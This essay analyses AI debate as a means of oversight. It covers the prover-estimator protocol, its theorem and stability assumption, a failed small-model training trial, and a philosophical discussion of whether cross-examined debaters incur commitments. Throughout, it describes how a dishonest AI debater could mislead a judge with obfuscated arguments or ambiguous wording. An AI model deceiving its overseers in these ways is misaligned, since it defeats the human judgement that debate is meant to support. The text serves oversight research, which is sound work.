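*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes rules under which the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and argues for the answer. The other, the estimator, says how likely the prover's claims are to be true. The prover first receives a small reward, which is larger on average if the estimator thinks its answer is probably right. They then proceed as follows:

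1. The prover breaks the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator rated it too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

If the prover correctly says that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, it gains the size of the error and the estimator loses the same amount. If the prover gets the direction wrong, it loses that amount to the estimator. Later rounds count for more, and in the last one human judgement determines the error. In earlier rounds, the error comes from comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with the probabilities it then gives for the claim's parts.

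Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and still be certain that the whole argument is wrong. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, so its average gain is (0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0. In a debate where the opponent had to pick the false subclaim, the prover would win nine times out of ten.

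The estimator can't win by doubting everything. If it assigns a 50% probability to a claim that an honest prover knows is true, the prover can pursue it and gain 0.5 when the judge confirms it.

Cross-examination creates different incentives. A cross-examiner wins by exposing a contradiction in her opponent's case, so she gains nothing when he consistently defends an obfuscated argument. The estimator only has to express the right amount of doubt, and it is the player mainly penalized for being inconsistent. The rules do keep one piece of isolated questioning, in the last round, when the prover has to supply the relevant entries of its proof without seeing the rest of the debate, so that all the entries come from the same proof.

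According to the main theorem, the estimator can prevent the prover from gaining by dishonesty while using not much more computing power than the prover. How much more depends on the number of subclaims in each round. With q subclaims, the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round can have only a few subclaims.

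The proof constructs the estimator by starting with arbitrary probabilities and correcting them whenever the prover could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because every correction requires knowing the true answers. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but training still has to find it.

An honest prover needs a further assumption, called stability. Without it, the estimator could make a correct conclusion look very doubtful by casting a little doubt on each of many true subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong.

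Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and 40 of 60 do. Ten of those 40 would have to be overturned for the claim to be false. A 1% chance of error in each study therefore leaves at most a 4% chance that the claim is false, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 40 steps that all have to be right, a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 40% chance that the proof fails, so ρ is 40.

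A small ρ also makes training faster. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, an opponent who chooses at random reaches a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. If ρ is 2, the theorem suggests that training would get a useful signal after roughly 2^5, or 32, debates, ignoring constant factors.

If an argument isn't stable, a good estimator can still beat a dishonest prover, but an honest prover may also lose. The paper accepts this because the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from obfuscated ones. The paper suggests that debaters might have to supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

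### A first attempt to train the players

Guan and Hou tried to train language models to play this game on reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. Much stronger models judged the final subclaims by majority vote, in place of a person.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates on each question. After each iteration, the researchers adjusted the estimator to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 if a claim is true, 0 if it is false). An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25. The researchers updated the prover only every fifth iteration, because the theory requires an estimator that has adapted to the current prover.

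Training did not make the estimator's probabilities more accurate or teach the prover to earn more reward, as the theory suggests it should have. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly differed from the original model's. Larger models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, also showed no clear improvement. The largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

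One transcript suggests why. The prover's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the whole story. A prover that can't break down a claim sensibly can't make an honest argument under these rules, let alone an obfuscated one.

Guan and Hou say the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but their experiment is too limited to establish this. They updated the prover once every five iterations, so it had at most 20 updates in 100 iterations. The prover barely changed, so the experiment can't show where the incentives would eventually lead it. They also trained the estimator directly for accuracy, whereas in the theory it gains whatever the prover loses.

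The researchers acknowledge that their models were small and their debates shallow, and they don't claim to have refuted the theory. They also didn't test the protocol on arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol can defeat obfuscation.

### A fixed claim can still be false

Suppose the woman selling the used car had bought it from someone who hid a collision from her. She says it has never been in an accident, explains exactly what she means by "accident", and gives the same answers every time the buyer asks. He can hold her to these answers if his mechanic later finds damage. But he can't tell from her consistency whether the frame is bent, because she would have said the same things either way.

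Under the 2020 rules, the judge should treat an unchallenged argument as more likely to be right. If no objections remain, he should assume there was no obvious objection he would have accepted. This is sensible when the debaters could have found any flaw in the argument. When the argument is obfuscated, their failure to find a flaw is no more informative than the seller's consistency.

Even if the debaters could find every flaw they knew enough to find, their shared beliefs might be wrong. In the exchange about the box, the Google DeepMind researcher set aside the case of an inventor who sincerely believes in his machine, because debate is meant to produce the best answer the AI's knowledge allows.

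## Whether a cross-examined debater has made a commitment

The woman who sold the car without knowing it had been in a collision is still responsible for what she said. Cross-examination can make a debater's answers as consistent as hers, but it is less clear that the debater is then responsible to anyone for them.

Barnes and colleagues do not address whether a cross-examined debater has made a commitment. They write that cross-examination forces debaters to "commit" to their arguments in advance, but they mean only that an opponent can plan her attack around the answers. Her plan works whether or not the other debater has taken on any responsibility. Philosophers usually use "commitment" to mean that responsibility, and they developed their theories with human speakers in mind.

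### What a speaker takes on

In *What Is Assertion* (2011), MacFarlane sorts theories of assertion into four groups. They treat asserting something as expressing an attitude such as belief, making a move in a practice defined by its rules, proposing to add something to what everyone in the conversation takes for granted, or undertaking a commitment. He traces the last idea to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that someone who asserts a proposition makes himself responsible for its truth.

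Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher, set out a simple way to track commitments in *Fallacies* (1970). He describes conversations as games with strict rules, in which each player has a commitment store, a list of the statements he currently stands behind. When a player makes a statement, it goes onto his own list. It also goes onto the listener's list unless the listener denies it, asks for a reason or says that he isn't committed to it, so silence counts as acceptance. A player may ask "Why?" about a statement that is on the other's list but not on his own. The other must then support the statement, deny it or take it off his list by saying "no commitment". If a player's list contains both a statement and its negation, the other player can tell him to resolve the conflict, and he must give up one of them.

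Hamblin did not intend the list to record anyone's beliefs. A player who says something he doesn't believe is still committed to it.

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed this approach in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They separate assertions, which a speaker has to defend if challenged, from concessions, which he merely lets the other side use as premises. In what they call permissive discussions, a speaker can usually take back a commitment, though he may then have to give up other claims that lead to it. In rigorous discussions he can't. They also count a speaker's unvoiced underlying convictions as commitments, which they call "dark-side commitments". A good discussion can bring these to light even if the speaker wasn't aware of them.

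In Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994), everyone in a conversation keeps their own score of what each speaker is committed to and whether he is entitled to it, instead of relying on a shared list. A speaker who asserts something lets others repeat it on his authority. In return, if someone properly challenges him, he has to show that he is entitled to it, either by giving reasons or by sending the challenger to the person he heard it from. He is also committed to whatever follows from his words. If the seller says that she has been the car's only owner, she is committed to its never having belonged to her brother, even if she hasn't thought of him.

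### The debate rules beside the theories

The 2020 rules have a counterpart to each part of these theories, though it often works differently.

| Feature | Hamblin | Walton and Krabbe | Brandom | The 2020 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is on record | The statements each player has made or let pass | Assertions, concessions and underlying convictions | Each listener's own score for each speaker | The transcript, including the copies' answers that an examiner chooses to show |
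| Who may challenge | The other player, if he isn't committed to the statement himself | The other party, who may demand a defence of assertions but not of mere concessions | Anyone entitled to make a conflicting claim | The opponent, by objecting or by questioning a copy |
| What counts as a defence | A statement that supports the claim | An argument from premises the other party concedes | Reasons, or a reference to the speaker's source | A short argument, which the opponent can attack in turn |
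| How a speaker withdraws a claim | By saying "no commitment" | With possible knock-on effects in permissive discussions, and not at all in rigorous ones | By disavowing it | By conceding an objection, which corrects the claim |
| Who imposes the cost | Nobody, since the rules only limit the next move | The rules, which may make the speaker drop other claims too | Other speakers, who stop taking his word | The judge, whose verdict determines the reward |

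The written record is more reliable in a debate than in most conversations. A debater can number an earlier passage and refer to it by that number, and the judge can trust that the number stands for those exact words. Silence also matters, as it does in Hamblin's game, because the judge takes the lack of an objection as evidence that nobody had a good one.

An examiner in a debate can challenge a claim more easily than Brandom would allow. She can question a copy of the debater without claiming anything herself, and she can discard the answers she doesn't like. Brandom's challenger typically has to make a rival claim, which others can ask her to defend.

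A speaker in Brandom's theory is also accountable to the people he is talking to. In a debate, the opponent asks the questions, the judge decides whether the answers conflict, and the experimenter turns the verdict into a reward. The penalty is also harsher, since a debater caught in a lie is supposed to lose, while Hamblin's player only has to drop one of his two conflicting statements before the conversation continues.

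### What a copy would have said

A commitment store contains what a player said or did not object to. When an examiner questions a restored copy of the debater, she learns what the debater would have said if someone had asked. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater's store would contain the sentence "its displacement increases" and nothing about whether the displacement includes the air. He could therefore choose a meaning later, which cross-examination is supposed to prevent.

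The words "its displacement increases" cause trouble because they are consistent both with counting the air and with leaving it out. The copy's answer therefore isn't one of the consequences that Brandom's speaker is committed to without noticing.

Dark-side commitments are a closer match, since questioning brings them out too. But the debater may have no commitment to bring out. If 29 of 30 copies say that the displacement includes only the ice, the debater plausibly had that meaning in mind already. If 17 say so and 13 say the opposite, each copy may have made up its answer on the spot. Barnes and colleagues nevertheless have the honest debater choose her attack according to the most common answer. This is good strategy even when the majority is slim, but a 57% chance of giving an answer doesn't commit a debater to it.

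The 2020 rules are also oddly lenient toward the speaker, because they hold a debater to what it meant rather than to what its audience had a right to expect. Suppose the seller would have said, on the day she wrote her advertisement, that hitting a wall isn't an accident. A buyer could reasonably answer that he read the word as most people would, and that her private meaning shouldn't matter. Under the rules, her private meaning would decide the dispute, provided she kept to it, though the judge might still object that it is perverse.

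An answer becomes more like an ordinary statement once the examiner shows it to the judge, because it is then in the transcript and the examiner can question the copy about it too. In good-faith backtracking, the answer is even more like an ordinary statement, because a human debater confirms it before the debate resumes. This may well give the debaters the same incentives as questioning a copy. But the human debater has told his opponent what he means, and the model has not done so in its current run.

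### Taking a claim back

Some philosophers use retraction to argue that assertion involves commitment. People can take back what they assert, and there would be nothing to take back if they hadn't committed themselves to anything. MacFarlane describes a retraction as making the original assertion "null and void".

The rules for debate come closest to letting a debater withdraw a claim when she concedes an objection. The objection then becomes part of her argument, as a correction to her claim. But the rules give her no move for withdrawing a claim on her own initiative. She has to wait for her opponent to object, and he may prefer to raise her mistake later.

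A debater may also concede an objection without accepting it. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that he has a better than 10% chance of winning on. The honest debater has a reason to challenge the objection only if she is more likely to win that way than by conceding. If she would win 80% of the time by challenging it and 85% by conceding, she does best to concede, even if she knows the objection is wrong. Conceding would then put a falsehood into her argument, so her interest in winning conflicts with her honesty. The judge will also misread her concession, because he has instructions to treat a conceded objection as probably a good one. Barnes and colleagues are "pretty sure" that these instructions are mistaken, but they had not settled on a replacement.

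Cross-examination creates a further difficulty for a debater who honestly changes her mind. Suppose she first uses "displacement" to refer only to the ice, then realises while working through the physics that her argument needs the total. She explains the change in round three. Her opponent questions a copy of her from round one, which says that displacement means only the ice. Both answers were honest when given, but the judge sees two conflicting statements, much as he would if she had been dodging the question.

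The seller can avoid this by phoning the buyer with a correction, because from then on she stands by the correction. A debater can announce a correction too, but her earlier copies won't receive it and will go on defending the old claim. Their isolation prevents a dishonest debater from warning his copies, but it also prevents an honest one from correcting hers. The judge therefore has to make any allowance for her change of mind, and can see in the transcript that she withdrew the claim before anyone questioned the copy.

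If debaters could withdraw claims as freely as Hamblin's players can, the ambiguity problem would return. The dishonest debater could say "no commitment" to whichever reading was under attack and carry on with the other. Walton and Krabbe's permissive discussions suggest a better rule, under which a debater who drops a claim must also drop whatever depends on it. If the dishonest debater gives up the claim that total displacement increases, he can no longer say that the water spills over, unless he finds other support for it. An honest debater would lose less by withdrawing a claim if her conclusion had other support. The judge would have to work out which claims depend on which, though the honest debater could point out the connection.

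Such a rule would still be hard on an honest debater whose whole case rested on the claim she withdrew, because a debate, unlike Hamblin's conversations, has to end with a winner.

### Commitment or predictable behaviour

If these details could be fixed, one could argue that the debater is committed, because the theories require so little. Hamblin's players needn't believe what they say to be committed to it. Brandom's speakers have commitments because other people hold them to what they say, and a debater's opponent and judge do the same. The rules require the debater to support its claims and stay consistent, and it loses if the judge catches it breaking them.

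Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, describe similar expectations in ordinary conversation. They think advanced chatbots already meet these expectations to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly, but they treat this only as a reason to take the idea of chatbot assertion seriously. In cross-examination, somebody also checks whether the debater meets the expectations and penalizes it if it doesn't.

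Many of the usual objections are about whether a model can assert anything, which is a separate question from whether it has made a commitment. Peter Pagin argued in 2004 that a person can explicitly undertake to justify a statement without asserting it. He meant this as a problem for theories that define assertion as commitment, but it also suggests that a debater could be committed to a claim even if it can't assert anything. Similarly, organisers assign a student debater her side and nobody assumes that she believes it, but she still has to defend what she says until the round is over.

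*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) makes the related point that even if models can't assert because they lack beliefs and intentions, what they do instead, which could be called "quasi-assertion", needn't work any differently as communication. A listener may get the same knowledge from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. The speaker's sincerity matters even less in a debate, since the judge relies on the opponent to expose false claims and isn't supposed to take anyone's word.

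The best reply is that a standard this low counts too many things as making commitments. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that only something that others can sanction can make assertions. Williams and Bayne quote Butlin and Viebahn's example of a thermometer with a button that people press when its reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its mistakes, and their button presses change how it behaves, but it seems absurd to say that it has made a commitment to anyone about the temperature.

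Unlike the thermometer, a debater can say what it meant, give a reason and concede a point. A defender of commitment could require these abilities, which would rule out the thermometer. But Butlin and Viebahn draw a different lesson from the example. They think the thermometer falls short because it has nothing to lose.

Butlin and Viebahn set three conditions for a speaker to be open to sanction, and cross-examination helps meet some more than others. First, other people have to keep track of the speaker's credibility, which an opponent with ten restored copies does very thoroughly. Second, the speaker has to be sensitive to this. Butlin and Viebahn allow that training on human assessments may make some models sensitive to it, and training on a judge's verdicts could do the same. Third, losing credibility has to be bad for the speaker, which sharper questions or a stricter judge can't bring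 about. They suggest that this would probably require the system to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either requirement.

From this point of view, the protocol produces only predictable behaviour. A reward changes how the model argues in later debates, but the run that contradicted itself has ended by then, so the reward does not serve as a rebuke to that debater. It is as if the buyer, instead of blaming the seller, could have her replaced by someone slightly more careful.

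Brandom partly supports this side, because he denies that behaving regularly is enough for following a norm. Iron reliably rusts in the rain, but it doesn't classify the rain as wet. He also distinguishes between beating a man with sticks for entering a hut without the proper token and barring him from a festival for it. A beating could discourage any animal that dislikes pain. The ban changes what the man is entitled to do, so it only makes sense among people who keep track of entitlements. A training reward looks more like the beating, and the model may not even dislike a low one.

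Schlangen (2025), a linguist at the University of Potsdam, made an even broader argument in a talk. He argued that assertion requires personhood, so language models don't assert because they aren't persons. He also shows in his slides that anyone who accepts this premise and is sure that models do assert would have to conclude that they are persons. The argument therefore won't persuade someone who doubts that assertion requires personhood, and it doesn't directly address the kind of commitment a student takes on for one round.

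The strongest reply to the sceptics is that a debater can be held responsible when a prediction about it fails. If a forecaster predicts rain and the day is dry, the forecaster made the mistake. But if an examiner expects a debater's copies to agree and they split evenly, the rules count the split against the debater, as people hold a broken undertaking against whoever gave it. The judge's verdict also resembles the ban from the festival, because the debater can no longer rely on its claim. On this reply, the sceptics have considered only the reward, which the experimenter hands out afterwards.

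A debater under cross-examination can lose because its statement doesn't match its own earlier one. Its earlier statements therefore affect what it may say next, which is most of what Hamblin meant by commitment. A sceptic can object that all training assigns fault by reducing reward, even when a program labels a picture of a cat "dog" and hasn't gone back on anything. But that program loses reward because its label doesn't match the picture, regardless of any label it gave before.

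So a debater under these rules does seem to have commitments in Hamblin's sense. Whether it has them in Butlin and Viebahn's more demanding sense depends on whether anything can go badly for a model, and cross-examination provides no evidence about that. Their condition is about what a speaker is capable of, so it doesn't exclude a dying man with no heirs who owes a buyer the truth about a bad car but may have nothing to lose by selling it. He is still the kind of being that can have something to lose.

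Williams and Bayne look for a middle position. They argue from the way people come to make assertions that there must be a category of proto-assertion, and they place some chatbots in it as borderline cases. The comparison with children is useful because parents hold a small child to what she says before she understands what a promise is, partly so that she will come to understand it. Training a debater may teach it only what it can get away with, though for a while it might behave as if it understood what a commitment is.

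### Who is bound

A commitment must also belong to someone or something, and a debate has several candidates. The run of the model that wrote the disputed claim is a poor candidate, because it ended when it finished its message. Even without cross-examination, a new run of the model writes the debater's next message, working from a longer transcript.

By contrast, the copy that answers the examiner can respond to a challenge, but it has nothing to gain or lose, and it takes no further part unless the examiner asks it a follow-up question. Starting from a remark of Brandom's about challenges, Jeremy Wanderer argues that Brandom's account of conversation needs a relation in which one person addresses another. In cross-examination, the examiner doesn't have this relation with the debater who stands to lose from the answer. She addresses her question to the copy, and the debater doesn't know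 that she asked.

Perhaps the copy speaks on the debater's behalf. Williams and Bayne discuss the philosopher Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She does the talking, but the request and the responsibility are her father's. However, the father told his daughter what to ask for. The current debater can't dismiss the copy or tell it anything, and the copy is useful precisely because the debater can't tell it anything.

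Nickel concludes that responsibility for what a machine says lies with people or companies, or with nobody. That would mean the developer is bound. Williams and Bayne object that someone who speaks through a proxy is normally easy to identify, as the father is. In debate training, the developer is easy to identify but isn't making the claims. It has one system argue that the water spills over and another argue that it doesn't, so it would contradict itself in every debate if it were committed to both. The developer may well be responsible for running the debates fairly and for what it later tells customers about the trained model's answers, but neither responsibility commits it to a claim about the iceberg.

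Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also rejects treating the owner as the real speaker. He thinks the responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, which leaves an uncomfortable choice between denying that chatbots really speak and broadening our notion of responsibility. Part of the difficulty, he says, is that speakers' commitments hold between particular parties, so a general duty to build reliable software doesn't replace what a speaker owes to the person he is talking to.

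But "the chatbot itself" could still mean more than one thing. If it means the trained model, self-play causes a problem, because the same model argues both sides. The model as a whole can't lose a debate, and it constantly contradicts itself because its two sides are meant to disagree.

A judge can penalize two conflicting answers as inconsistent only if they came from one speaker. If one person says that the water rises and another says that it doesn't, they are only disagreeing. Human speakers can usually be told apart by their bodies, but for copies of a model, the rules of the debate have to specify which answers belong to the same speaker. The 2020 rules do this by side. An answer from a restored copy of the dishonest debater counts as the dishonest debater's own, but an answer from the opponent doesn't, even though the same model produced both.

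The best candidate is therefore the debater, meaning one side of one debate. It includes every run that speaks for that side, and it can win or lose. Lawyers use "the defence" in much the same way, and can say that the defence has changed its story even if a different barrister is now speaking. But this kind of commitment lasts only as long as the debate. In the next debate, the same model may have to argue that the water level falls, and it can do so without breaking a commitment.
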